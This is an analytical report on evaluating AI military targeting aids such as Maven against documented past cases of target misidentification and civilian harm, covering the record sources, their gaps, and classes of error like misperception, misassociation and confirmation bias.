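# Using records of past target misidentification to evaluate AI targeting aids

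## What an AI targeting aid does and what counts as misidentification

An AI targeting aid, which researchers also call a decision-support system, is software that finds, ranks, checks or recommends possible targets for a military attack while a person decides whether to attack. Misidentification, a much older problem, occurs when armed forces mistake a civilian person or object for a lawful military target and attack it. Investigators, casualty recorders and reporters have documented some of these errors in detail, including the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. An evaluator can use their records to test an aid by giving it the information that people had before a mistaken strike and checking whether its output points towards the same error.

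### From first sighting to strike

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines targeting as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them, which covers much more than aiming. It defines a target as anything "considered for possible engagement or other actions", so a building can be recorded as a target even if no one ever attacks it.

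*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published targeting doctrines into four phases. First, commanders set goals. Staff then identify targets, list them and choose a means of attack. Next, a unit carries out the mission, and finally analysts assess the result. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones.

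Much of the identifying happens while staff build the lists. For each possible target they keep a target file, a record of its location, its supposed use and the intelligence behind it. (US forces call this an electronic target folder.) Staff can observe some details directly, such as a building's size, but they usually have to infer what the building is for. The US Air Force acknowledges that working out a target's function can take "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning". Analysts often rely on pattern of life, an inference about who someone is or what a place is for, based on movements and habits watched over time. This can be ambiguous, since a man who visits a weapons store every evening may be a fighter or may be delivering bread.

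Targets then go through vetting and validation, which a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2016) instruction on developing targets covers along with target lists. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine the case for the target. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, they expect the folder to already contain material such as notes on likely collateral damage and on what intelligence a strike would gain or lose. Validation is roughly the stage where the command decides whether it may lawfully attack the target.

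Staff also check the target against the no-strike list, which names places, such as schools and hospitals, that forces may not attack unless the command formally removes them from the list. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which a later version has replaced, each regional US command keeps the list for its own area, and the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains data on religious, educational, medical and other protected sites. The list does not protect a clinic that the database records as a warehouse.

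A collateral damage estimate forecasts the harm that a planned weapon would do to civilians and civilian objects around the target. Commanders use it to judge whether that harm would be out of proportion to the military gain. The estimate assumes that the target itself has been correctly identified, so a strike on a lone farmer whom everyone believes to be a fighter can go ahead with an estimate of zero civilian deaths. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff revised the method in 2015, they reworded its first question to make clear that identifying the target is not primarily the estimating analyst's job.

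Positive identification is the check that does apply to the farmer. It is the judgement, to a standard the command sets, that the person or object in view is the lawful target staff believe it to be. The law of war also requires doing everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it.

The time available for this work depends on when the target appears. Deliberate targeting covers targets that staff know about early enough to include in a plan, while dynamic targeting covers those that appear too late for the plan or force a change to it. In dynamic targeting, crews and analysts work through a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The US Air Force warns against equating deliberate targeting with fixed objects and dynamic targeting with moving ones. For example, a building that someone notices an hour before a raid is a dynamic target, and a vehicle with a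 predictable route can be a planned one.

### What the software does, with Maven as the example

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that "Maven" now refers to a whole programme, which includes software for recognising targets automatically. The Maven Smart System is the platform people use on screen, and it draws on that software and many other sources.

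One function of an AI targeting aid is to detect objects in imagery. Developers train a computer-vision model on pictures in which people have already marked the trucks, aircraft or buildings, and the trained model then marks similar shapes in new satellite images or drone video. Maven displays these marks as yellow boxes, and users can review the labels. For Somalia, where US forces began using Maven in December 2017, developers trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars. Such a model can label a shape as a truck, person or crate, but the label doesn't indicate whether the crate holds rockets or oranges.

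Maven also merges video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. These used to sit in separate systems with incompatible formats, and analysts sometimes had to work from printouts. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, has said that staff once spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together. By 2024 the Maven installation at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Matching is the delicate part of merging, because the software has to link a phone to a man and the man to a car. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, produced with the AI Now Institute, describes a fictional strike and adds technical notes. In it, the software links a suspicious phone to a 30-year-old called Christo through the SIM card's registration. If Christo had lent the phone to a cousin, the software would have counted everything the cousin did with it against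 Christo.

A third job is ranking and recommending, and systems differ in what they rank. Maven, as CSIS describes it, ranks means of attack. A user picks a target, and the software proposes aircraft or other assets and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. Other systems reportedly rank people. According to Blanchard and Bruun, someone becomes a potential target when data on his habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to *+972 Magazine*, gave most residents of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 and proposed those above a threshold as militants. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, uses this account to illustrate how such a system could work, and notes that its factual basis is disputed.

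Language models, the technology behind chatbots, do the fourth job, summarising intelligence. In Maven they take questions in ordinary English, process documents that users upload, and look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Anthropic's model Claude has done this job, but in 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove it. The model behind the summaries can therefore change while the screen looks much the same. These models can mistranslate text and make up information. Christo's troubles begin with an automatic translation of a text message as "launching soon", which an analyst who doesn't speak the dialect cannot check.

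*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and that people should name the system they mean. The same seems true of testing, since a test of image detection reveals little about translation. But the jobs are also connected. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. A tester therefore needs to know about each algorithm as well as the whole chain.

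Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war against Iran took place between those dates, and a Pentagon official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of it, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In an earlier series of exercises, an Army corps with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

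These all measure speed, volume or manpower. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about productivity and includes no count of wrong targets.

An aid differs from an autonomous weapon, which selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once someone has activated it. An autonomous weapon that wrongly classes a civilian as a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error by an aid leads to harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. The distinction can be unclear. Blanchard and Bruun point to the Patriot air-defence system, which has one mode in which the operator decides on each engagement and another in which the system fires by itself. The word "aid" describes a system's role and does not guarantee that it helps. In *AI in Military Decision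 Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) caution that "support" and "assist" imply an improvement in human decisions that may not be there.

### One street, four errors

In a hypothetical case, drones are watching a town where a white van is parked on a side street outside a plumber's shop. For the third night running, two men load long wrapped bundles into the van. The curtains are drawn in the flat above the shop. A commander orders a strike on the van, and civilians die.

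Suppose a plumber loads bundles of pipes at night for the next morning's work, and analysts read his routine as that of an armed group moving rockets. This is the simplest form of misidentification, in which people mistake ordinary behaviour for a threat.

Or perhaps an informant had correctly reported that an armed group would move rockets that night in a white van. The group's van was two streets away, but an analyst or a matching algorithm attached the report to the plumber's van. Attaching correct information about a threat to the wrong person, vehicle or place is called misassociation. It is one route to misidentification in the broad sense, because someone still took the civilians in the van for fighters. It needs its own name because the remedy is different. Knowing more about the plumber's trade might have cleared up the suspicion about his routine, but correcting this error required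 someone to check whether the report was about his van.

Wolf similarly distinguishes classifying (deciding whether a person is a member of the armed group) from identifying (deciding whether this is the particular person or building the attackers mean). Wolf's example of an identification failure is the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which attackers hit during the Kosovo war because they mistook it for a different building. Wolf suggests that older procedures usually needed only one of the two steps for each target. An aid that first proposes a name from a database and then has to find the person requires both steps, and either can fail.

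In another version, the van does hold rockets and the driver is a fighter, but nobody knows that a family is asleep behind the curtains. This is a case of undetected civilians, in which the target is identified correctly but the assessment of its surroundings is wrong.

The staff may also have made no mistakes. They knew about the family and chose a weapon and an angle that should have spared the flat, but the guidance failed and the bomb hit the house opposite. No improvement in identifying targets would have prevented this weapon failure.

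The four versions might look identical to someone on the street, and real strikes can combine them. For example, a crew can mistake the plumber for a fighter and also miss the family upstairs. But the differences matter a great deal when testing an aid. Software that interprets behaviour or matches reports to vehicles could cause or catch the errors about the van, while software that detects people might have found the family. A test of identification should exclude the guidance failure.

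### What an accuracy figure leaves open

Suppose a developer announces that a detection model is 95 percent accurate, meaning that it labels the vehicle correctly in 95 of every 100 test images. On the plumber's street, the model would most likely detect the van in all four versions. It would be correct each time, even though the men loading the van are civilians in two of the four.

Something like this may have happened in the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, while US special forces were raiding the nearby compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, Shabibi writes, drawing on a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told the broadcaster NPR that he and his two friends, who both died, were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military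 rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. A test of the detector would have scored the detection as a success whoever was inside, because it had correctly identified a vehicle.

Scoring the harder judgement, whether the people inside were fighters, requires knowing the true answer for every test case. In war, that answer often rests on the same kind of inference the test is supposed to examine. A score for one component also does not show how accurate the whole system is. A correct detection, a slightly wrong translation and a plausible match between a phone and a man can together produce the wrong target, and the reviewer at the end may not catch the error.

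None of this shows that aids make matters worse. An aid that detected a playground in recent imagery, or the family behind the curtains, might prevent a strike that people on their own would have approved. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the number of US strikes that involved its algorithms is still classified, so the finding doesn't establish the software's own effect. An accuracy figure doesn't establish it either, because it is an average over a developer's own test images. The cases that matter here are particular strikes in which capable people misidentified the target, and the average doesn't show whether an aid with only the information they had would have pointed them to the same van or given them a reason to stop.

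## Collecting the records of past errors and finding what they leave out

To test an aid on particular strikes, an evaluator has to use records that other people made for other purposes. Military staff assess whether a strike harmed civilians, commanders order investigations to establish the facts, and outside groups count the dead. Most of the gaps in these records result from how an incident gets into the files.

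### Who keeps the records and what is in them

CNA (2024), a research organisation that analyses operations for the US military, based a study of large-scale combat on more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from the past two decades. An earlier CNA report, *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022), refers to "thousands" of incidents in places including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. Much of this work began with studies that Larry Lewis, a CNA analyst, did for the US Joint Staff during the war in Afghanistan. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for JCOA, the Joint Staff division that collects lessons from operations, reports that reliable counts of civilian casualties in Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war, and required new reporting procedures and a dedicated staff.

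Outsiders have limited access to this collection. CNA publishes only conclusions, percentages and short accounts of selected incidents, and the 2010 joint study that supports several of its findings on Afghanistan is not public. Outsiders can learn from CNA what to look for, but they would need the military's cooperation to build test cases from the incidents.

The files available to outsiders came out through a lawsuit. In 2017 Azmat Khan, an investigative reporter, began requesting the US military's assessments of alleged civilian casualties in the air war against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, and in 2018 she sued for them. By the time Khan (2021) published her findings in *The New York Times*, she had 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments. These total more than 5,400 pages and cover strikes from September 2014 to January 2018. The military had found 216 of the allegations credible.

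A good assessment includes much of what a tester wants: the intelligence behind the target, the estimate of civilian deaths, a description of the video, and chat logs in which crews and analysts described what they saw in real time. Poor ones may have only a paragraph explaining their conclusion. Many assessments have redactions or missing attachments. The forms have no boxes for the specific factors behind an error, and the few fields for causes or lessons are mostly empty or redacted.

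The Times also sent reporters to the sites of 60 incidents that the military had found credible, and to about three dozen others that it had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of the credible sites, they located the exact point of impact and found survivors or witnesses. There they photographed wreckage and checked deaths against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, later reviewed the credible assessments for recurring causes with a team of research assistants. They mainly wanted to establish when such a mistake becomes a crime, but their article is also the fullest guide to what the files contain.

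Assessments mainly establish what happened, whereas formal investigations can also establish why, according to *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (McNerney, Tarini and colleagues, 2022), a review that Congress ordered and the RAND Corporation carried out with CNA. The investigation of the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, for example, records how people watching an aid worker mistook ordinary acts, such as loading a package carefully, for signs of an attack plot. But such documents are scarce. Fewer than 12 percent of Khan's credible cases, about 25 strikes, led to a full investigation. McNerney and colleagues found that investigations varied widely in detail and that even people involved in an incident often never saw the results. Since a commander decides whether to order an investigation, strikes that drew attention are probably also over-represented.

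Outside groups start with accounts from the places where strikes happened. Airwars gathers local news and social media reports of civilian harm and sometimes passes details to US commands. Its allegations prompted most of the assessments that Khan obtained. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International interview witnesses, medical staff and local officials. None of these groups can see strike logs or drone video unless the military releases them. Their totals are often far higher than the official ones. For US operations in Syria in 2019, McNerney and colleagues compare a US figure of 21 civilian deaths with outside estimates of 490 to 1,118.

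A test case needs both the military's files, which show what people knew and believed before the strike, and outside records, which are often the best evidence of who was really there. This limits testers to incidents where someone has matched an outside account to a military file.

### How a report becomes credible

A report of civilian harm can come from inside the military, as when a pilot thinks he saw a civilian in the rubble, or from outside it. Staff first check quickly whether the date and place match a US or coalition strike. If they do, staff open a fuller assessment and ask the unit that carried out the strike for video, logs and other records. They find the report credible if it is "more likely than not" that the strike killed or injured civilians, and non-credible otherwise. Defense officials told McNerney and colleagues that they read "more likely than not" as a probability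 of at least 51 percent.

Staff may use that second label when they have good evidence that no civilian was hurt, or when they have no useful evidence. In Khan's files, most of the non-credible cases lacked evidence. Staff closed about a quarter of them because the report lacked details, such as a specific location or a 48-hour window. They closed more than half because they could find no matching strike in their logs, or found too many possible matches. Most cases were closed before staff looked at any video.

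The logs themselves were unreliable, so an allegation with the correct location could fail to match them. Hathaway and Khan quote an officer who wrote that the strike log "shouldn't be used to identify strikes". For one strike in Mosul, the coordinates the military gave Airwars were more than eight kilometres from the target named in its own file, on the other side of the city. For another, the file put the target 11 kilometres north of Raqqa, but the coordinates were for a field more than 100 kilometres to the south-east.

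When staff did find the strike, they relied mostly on video that crews had recorded to check whether the weapon had worked. The footage often lasted seconds or a few minutes, too short to show rescuers bringing anyone out, and it couldn't show people under a collapsed roof. McNerney and colleagues cite a study of Afghanistan in 2010 that compared such video reviews with investigations on the ground. In 19 of 21 cases, the reviewers had missed civilian casualties that ground investigators later found.

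Across all 1,311 assessments from the air war in Iraq and Syria, investigators visited the site of one strike and interviewed survivors or witnesses in two cases. A spokesman for US Central Command told Khan that this may be impossible in hostile territory. That is a fair defense of the investigators, but it doesn't make the video better evidence. The military recorded dead or injured children in 27 percent of the credible cases, while the Times found them at 62 percent of the sites in its ground sample.

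Staff also applied a slightly different standard of proof from the stated one. McNerney and colleagues sampled from more than 3,000 assessments and related documents, and found that for strikes on buildings the military often wanted positive proof from its own sources. Staff treated a video without visible casualties as grounds for rejecting a report, even where the camera could not have shown any. They changed some of these findings to credible when more footage turned up. In one file that Hathaway and Khan describe, the officer wrote that he would have rejected the report if his repeated requests had not produced the video.

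A credible finding establishes that civilians were harmed, but not that anyone misidentified the target, since the victims may have been passers-by. A non-credible finding should not be used as an example of a correct strike, because for testing it is closer to a missing answer.

### Why the figures for misidentification disagree

The military's own accounts show misidentification in only 4 percent of the 216 credible cases, or about nine strikes. At the sites the Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. CNA (2018) attributes about half of all civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to misidentification.

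The 4 percent is probably too low, because a misidentification is counted only if someone finds out that the dead were not fighters, and reviewers usually start from the belief that led to the strike. After a 2017 strike in Mosul killed 16 civilians, the chat log mentioned a wounded man coming out of the ruins, whom the military took for an Islamic State fighter. The military did not acknowledge the civilian deaths until 2020. A former high-level official told Khan that inside the military "you would almost never know" about such a mistake. Lewis and a colleague also argued, in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 Joint Chiefs study, that one should expect US reports to undercount misidentifications systematically when there are few troops on the ground.

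Other kinds of harm are much easier to see from the air. In more than half of the credible cases, someone entered the target area after the weapon had left the aircraft, often in full view of the camera. These deaths made up only 10 percent of the casualties that the military acknowledged. McNerney and colleagues report a similar pattern, using figures from the 2018 study. Military sources identified 168 of 191 credible incidents in Iraq and Syria, yet outside reports accounted for 58 percent of the civilian casualties that the Pentagon identified from 2015 to 2017. McNerney and colleagues explain that military sources tend to detect small incidents in the open or in vehicles and to miss strikes on buildings, which usually harm many more people.

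The Times figure is therefore probably closer to the truth for that air war, but it is uncertain. Hathaway and Khan describe the deaths and injuries behind it as coming from incidents that the military had deemed credible, which suggests that the figure is based on the 35 sites where reporters found the impact point. If so, 17 percent is six of the 35. Even a random sample of 35 would be compatible with a true share of about 8 to 33 percent, and this sample wasn't random, because reporters could count only places they could reach and where they could find someone who had been there.

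The average of the three figures, about 24 percent, is meaningless, partly because the 4 and 17 percent are shares of incidents while CNA's half is a share of casualties. The comparable Times figure is the "nearly a third" of deaths and injuries, and using it narrows the gap.

The operations were different too. In Afghanistan, US troops on the ground often fired in self-defence at people whose behaviour seemed threatening. Soldiers at one observation post mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In Iraq and Syria, the incidents were airstrikes, most directed from remote operations centres. The difference matters for choosing test cases as well as for comparing percentages, because software that analyses drone video has little bearing on a shooting at a checkpoint. An unknown part of CNA's half concerns decisions that a targeting aid would not have affected.

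Definitions account for more of the difference. JCOA divides civilian casualties mainly into two groups, misidentification and collateral damage from attacks on real enemies. Khan uses more categories and lets them overlap. At the sites the Times visited, failure to detect civilians contributed to nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries, and secondary explosions contributed to half. With misidentification included, the shares add up to well over 100 percent.

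Some cases could also go under more than one heading. Khan discusses the 2016 strike on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, which killed more than 120 villagers, as a failure to detect civilians. But survivors said there was no evidence that Islamic State had been near the houses. If they were right, the attackers had mistaken civilian homes for a military target, which many people would call misidentification.

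The sources are also less independent than they look. Lewis wrote the JCOA paper, co-wrote the RAND review and helped write the dissenting footnote, and CNA's account of Afghanistan relies heavily on his earlier studies. He knows the material unusually well, but any bias in how he classifies incidents would affect several of these findings.

An evaluator who trusts the official accounts and draws a proportional test set of 100 recorded incidents will get about four misidentifications instead of 17. With only four, one answer changes the score on them by 25 percentage points. More than half of the 100 cases would involve someone entering the area after the weapon's release, and those cases reveal very little about how well an aid checks targets.

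If the higher rate is right, the other 130 misidentifications are among the 1,000 incidents, filed under other causes. A proportional sample would then contain too few known misidentifications and some unrecognized ones. It is better to seek out misidentifications deliberately and check incidents filed under other causes against outside evidence. The search should include planned strikes, because in the Times's ground sample misidentification was just as frequent in strikes planned far in advance. An evaluator can't use the proportions in a set built this way to estimate how often misidentification happens.

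### What is missing from every collection

All these collections begin with harm or a claim of harm, so they contain very little about the times when people correctly identified a fighter, or watched a suspicious man for another hour and realised he was a farmer. Near misses are just as scarce. In one Mosul case, the operators twice called off an attack because civilians came into view. The assessment records this only because shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart when they did fire.

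A test set needs to include correct decisions as well as errors. If it contained only mistaken strikes, a program that advised against every attack would get a perfect score despite being useless.

Files on past errors also can't show how reliably a given sign indicates a military target. Before a 2015 strike on two homes in Mosul, analysts saw men opening and closing a gate for arriving cars and took this as a sign that Islamic State controlled the building. Judging how poor a sign it was would require knowing how often people do the same at real headquarters and at ordinary houses, but the files cover only the cases where the inference was wrong.

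Even when an error was recorded, the video may be missing. Sometimes the equipment failed or no aircraft filmed the strike, and sometimes the unit did not keep the footage, although the rules required it. McNerney and colleagues report that when the military replaced the system that stored its strike video, an official had to fly to another country to fetch a hard copy of the database. Staff had the most trouble finding footage of strikes in defence of their own or partner forces. A test built from the surviving video will therefore contain too few of these urgent decisions.

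Some of the gaps in the records may be deliberate. An analyst who captured strike imagery told Khan that superior officers would have the cameras pointed elsewhere when "they knew if they'd just hit a bad target". This is one anonymous account, but the Times also found that omissions, redactions and missing documents were often associated with Talon Anvil, a secret strike cell. People who had worked with the cell said it often bypassed safeguards for civilians. If the worst cases are more likely to lack evidence, the surviving files make past errors look milder and more innocent than they were.

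Nearly all of this material comes from the United States. Hathaway and Khan chose that country partly because they had its records, so its prominence here does not show that other armed forces make fewer mistakes. The US military did not systematically track harm by its partners. In Iraq, when reports seemed to concern Iraqi attacks, coalition staff forwarded them to the Iraqi forces and did not follow up. The Dutch defence minister worked to suppress the findings on a 2015 bombing by Dutch aircraft in Hawija, Iraq, which killed as many as 70 civilians.

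An evaluator who relies on the available files is testing an aid mostly against American sensors, procedures and habits of description. The files are also getting old. Khan's files end in January 2018, a month after US forces began using Maven in Somalia, so they contain little evidence about errors that people made while using such software.

### Rates of harm and the drone comparison

Calculating an error rate requires the number of attacks as well as the number of errors. Khan reports that US forces carried out more than 50,000 airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years. Dividing her 216 credible cases by that number would give a reassuringly low but meaningless rate, because the assessments cover only Iraq and Syria, she received fewer than half of them, and the military had wrongly rejected some of the reports.

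Lewis had better data when he compared drones with crewed aircraft in Afghanistan. His study covered mid-2010 to mid-2011, and in July 2013 the military still kept all but its executive summary secret, according to the Geographical Imaginations blog post *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013). In a 2014 summary of later work, CNA reported the main result, that drone engagements were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements by crewed aircraft.

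Lewis told the blog Geographical Imaginations, for its post *Playing a blinder*, that an engagement here means any use of force against a target. If crewed aircraft had harmed civilians in one out of 200 engagements, to use an invented figure, drones would have done so in ten out of 200. When an engagement did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for both. The tenfold ratio doesn't show which type of aircraft caused more harm in total, because that also depends on how often each one attacked.

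This surprised many people because drones have high-resolution cameras and weapons designed to limit collateral damage. CNA blames the targeting process around the aircraft, including a complicated command structure and a failure to share information between the groups that needed it. It adds that the drone's apparent precision had made forces complacent, so they used inadequate procedures. CNA also cautions that the finding is specific to that period and setting.

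This explanation is plausible, but a tenfold difference in rates isn't enough to establish it. Missions weren't randomly assigned to drones and crewed aircraft. If drones more often pursued individuals who lived among civilians, or if crewed aircraft more often supported troops who could see the target, the rates would differ even with identical procedures. Drones may also have stayed after strikes and recorded harm that went unrecorded when crewed aircraft left. And because the rates include all civilian harm, they don't show how much of the difference came from misidentification.

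An outside comparison by Zenko and Wolf for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, produced an even larger ratio. They estimated that drone strikes were roughly thirty times more likely to kill a civilian than strikes by crewed aircraft, but acknowledged that neither the government nor research groups had wholly reliable data. Comparing units that use an AI aid with units that don't could mislead in the same way as either of these comparisons, for instance if commanders gave the software first to the units with the hardest targets.

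## Sorting past errors by how they came about

An evaluator has to sort incidents by how the wrong belief arose before building tests from them, because two misidentifications can require very different tests. If an analyst mistook a child for a piece of equipment, the evaluator should test how an aid handles small, blurred figures. If a crew attacked a hospital because it fitted a description they had heard over the radio, it matters more whether the aid detects a conflict between two facts about the location.

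### CNA's pathways and failures

CNA sorts incidents in two ways, one of which is by how the harm happened. CNA's *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation* identifies twelve "pathways to harm" and finds at least one in every incident that CNA analysed. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* groups these mechanisms under two main causes, which have twelve variations in total.

Four of them lead to misidentification. People take civilians for a threat because of their appearance, behaviour or some other information, or they make a misassociation, as with the plumber's van.

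The other eight concern civilians near a real target. Commanders sometimes expect the harm and accept it as proportionate, but more often nobody expects it. The civilians may have been out of sight when staff made the collateral damage estimate, or they may have arrived later. In a dynamic attack, staff may have had too little time to look for them, or they may have walked or driven in just as the crew fired. The weapon can also miss, damage the building next door as well as its target, or set off explosives stored at the site.

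CNA believes that AI could help with all twelve, at least partly. It reached this view by matching kinds of software to causes of harm, and has not shown that the software would work.

CNA's other scheme is about why nobody prevented the harm. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, list four general types of failure:

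- Communication or command breaks down, so that someone knows a fact that would have stopped the attack but the people deciding never hear it.
- Forces know too little about the civilian environment, meaning where civilians are and what they use buildings for.
- People rely on biased judgements and untested assumptions.
- Forces don't look for ways to reduce the risk, even when they have some.

*Leveraging AI* describes a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road military forces often used and thought they might be laying a bomb. Nothing required an immediate attack, so the crew moved to another angle to check, and from there the two were clearly children.

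Lewis and colleagues compare the four failures to holes in slices of Swiss cheese, with harm occurring when the holes line up. They therefore list the same strike under several failures, and the attack on a hospital in Kunduz appears under three of the four. This sorting suits an armed force deciding what to fix. A tester has to decide which piece of information to change, and so needs narrower classes based on where the false belief came from or what strengthened it. The five classes below are defined this way, although a real strike can belong to more than one.

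### Five routes to the wrong target

In November 2015, US forces struck what they took for an Islamic State fighting position in Ramadi, Iraq, after observers saw someone dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building. Reviewers later concluded that the object was "a person of small stature", who looked the way a child would beside an adult. Hathaway and Khan found the same confusion in other files. After a 2016 strike in Manbij, Syria, two men fled carrying a larger and a smaller object, which analysts later thought might be a child and an infant.

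In this class of error, someone misperceives an object, and an image detector can do the same. Before using the Ramadi case, though, a tester should find out whether the "object" was part of the reason for the attack. If observers thought it was a weapon going into a fighting position, their mistake contributed to the misidentification of the building. If the building was already a target, the child was an undetected civilian and the case belongs in a different test.

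In Mosul, the observers correctly saw people but misunderstood what they were doing. Partly because of men seen at the gate, the military believed that the two homes it struck in 2015 were an Islamic State "Joint Coordination Center". The strike killed four civilians and injured two. Nobody had seen a weapon, but the military's report discounted this because Islamic State avoided displaying weapons. Reviewers later thought that more video might have shown women and domestic activity, but an equipment error had left no recording to check.

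The explanation about hidden weapons may well be true, but failing to see any still matters. Suppose that observers would see a weapon at 20 percent of real headquarters and at 1 percent of family homes (both figures are invented). Seeing a weapon would be strong evidence of a headquarters, because it is 20 times as likely there. Observers would see none at 80 percent of headquarters and 99 percent of homes, so seeing none is weak evidence of a home. If seeing a weapon would raise the suspicion, seeing none must lower it at least slightly. If analysts disregard the absence, watching for weapons can only strengthen the case for an attack.

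The words people use can have a similar effect. Lewis and colleagues describe a helicopter crew in Afghanistan who saw two people digging around a wall and called it "suspicious digging". Because of that description, the crew treated them as a threat and attacked. The two people were civilians repairing a local path. A language model summarising a log of this incident would receive the crew's word "suspicious" along with the report of digging.

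A belief can also gain strength from evidence that fits several explanations. In November 2016, a special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria. (The title of the military's record gives the year as 2015. A tester would have to resolve this, because the date determines what people could have known.) The task force saw white bags in a walled compound and took them to be ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser used in homemade bombs. It struck a truck leaving the compound and saw what looked like secondary explosions, which suggested that the truck had been carrying explosives. It then got approval to strike three buildings.

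The later assessment found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions. The truck had been close to a building, which reflected the blast in a way that looked like further explosions. The compound was "more likely a cotton gin", a facility that separates cotton fibre from seeds. The military accepted that two civilians had died, and one of the people who fled was a child.

This is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. The task force believed that the bags held ammonium nitrate, so a large flash looked like ammonium nitrate exploding. The flash could test that belief only if someone judged it without assuming what was in the bags, and asked how often an ordinary truck looks the same when a missile hits it beside a wall. The first strike also produced the evidence for the next ones, so an early error led directly to a larger one.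 Afterwards the task force still defended the target, but as a source of revenue rather than explosives, citing a news report that Islamic State controlled three-quarters of Syria's cotton production.

The Kunduz strike began with information about a different building. On 3 October 2015, US ground forces in the Afghan city called for support from an AC-130, a heavily armed aircraft. The ground controller described a T-shaped building and gave the crew coordinates, which led to an open field. The crew found a T-shaped building 400 metres away, and after further discussion the controller cleared them to attack it. According to Lewis and colleagues, the intended target was an Afghan prison under siege by the Taliban. The building the crew had found was a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The crew fired 211 shells over an hour and a quarter and killed 42 civilians.

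The empty field was a warning that something was wrong with the location. The crew relied on the description instead of the coordinates. The armed people they saw near the building also seemed to fit the description, but Lewis and colleagues identify them as the hospital's guards.

Other information could have exposed the mistake. MSF had sent US and Afghan forces the hospital's coordinates three days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list at headquarters. But the military doesn't usually send that list over the data links that aircraft use, so neither the crew nor the ground forces had it. The roof had MSF flags on it, and a logo was visible from the air. *Leveraging AI* proposes software that recognises protective symbols such as the red cross, partly because operators looking through infrared cameras have trouble telling colours apart.

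A description can even be wrong from the start and still match another place. In Iraq in 2003, a ground controller told the pilot of an F-14 that the enemy was at a T-intersection. It was a four-way crossing, but the controller could see only three of its arms. The pilot found an actual T-intersection with troops at it and attacked. The troops were US special forces and their Kurdish partners, accompanied by civilians. The attack killed 19 Kurdish fighters and civilians.

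In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in 2010, the link between the information and the target was weaker still. US forces intercepted a message about joining together, hiding weapons and waiting for daylight. A drone crew noticed three vehicles and decided that these were probably the people in question. Lewis and colleagues describe the intercept as nondirectional. But in a PBS NewsHour interview with Schifrin and Rogin, Larry Lewis said of what appears to be the same strike that the forces knew a line of bearing and chose the nearest thing along it. In both versions, no one knew whether the message came from those vehicles. The convoy then drove away from the US troops, but the crew described it as "flanking" them. The attack killed 27 civilians.

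In Tabqa, Syria, the information was old because the military had identified four targets there long before its Syrian partners advanced on the town in March 2017. The case for one "headquarters" rested on a single report from October 2016 that an Islamic State security chief had frequented it. The file included a warning that there was no video of the site. Staff still claimed that only Islamic State used the building, and this claim was later used to justify removing it from the no-strike list. The evidence that only Islamic State used a second headquarters was no better.

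The intelligence on a supposed weapons factory was 10 and 28 months old and showed that the place had once been a bakery and food distribution centre. A supposed police station had been a fire station. Officials approved all four targets in a final review on 16 March, two days before the strikes, although much of the evidence was old.

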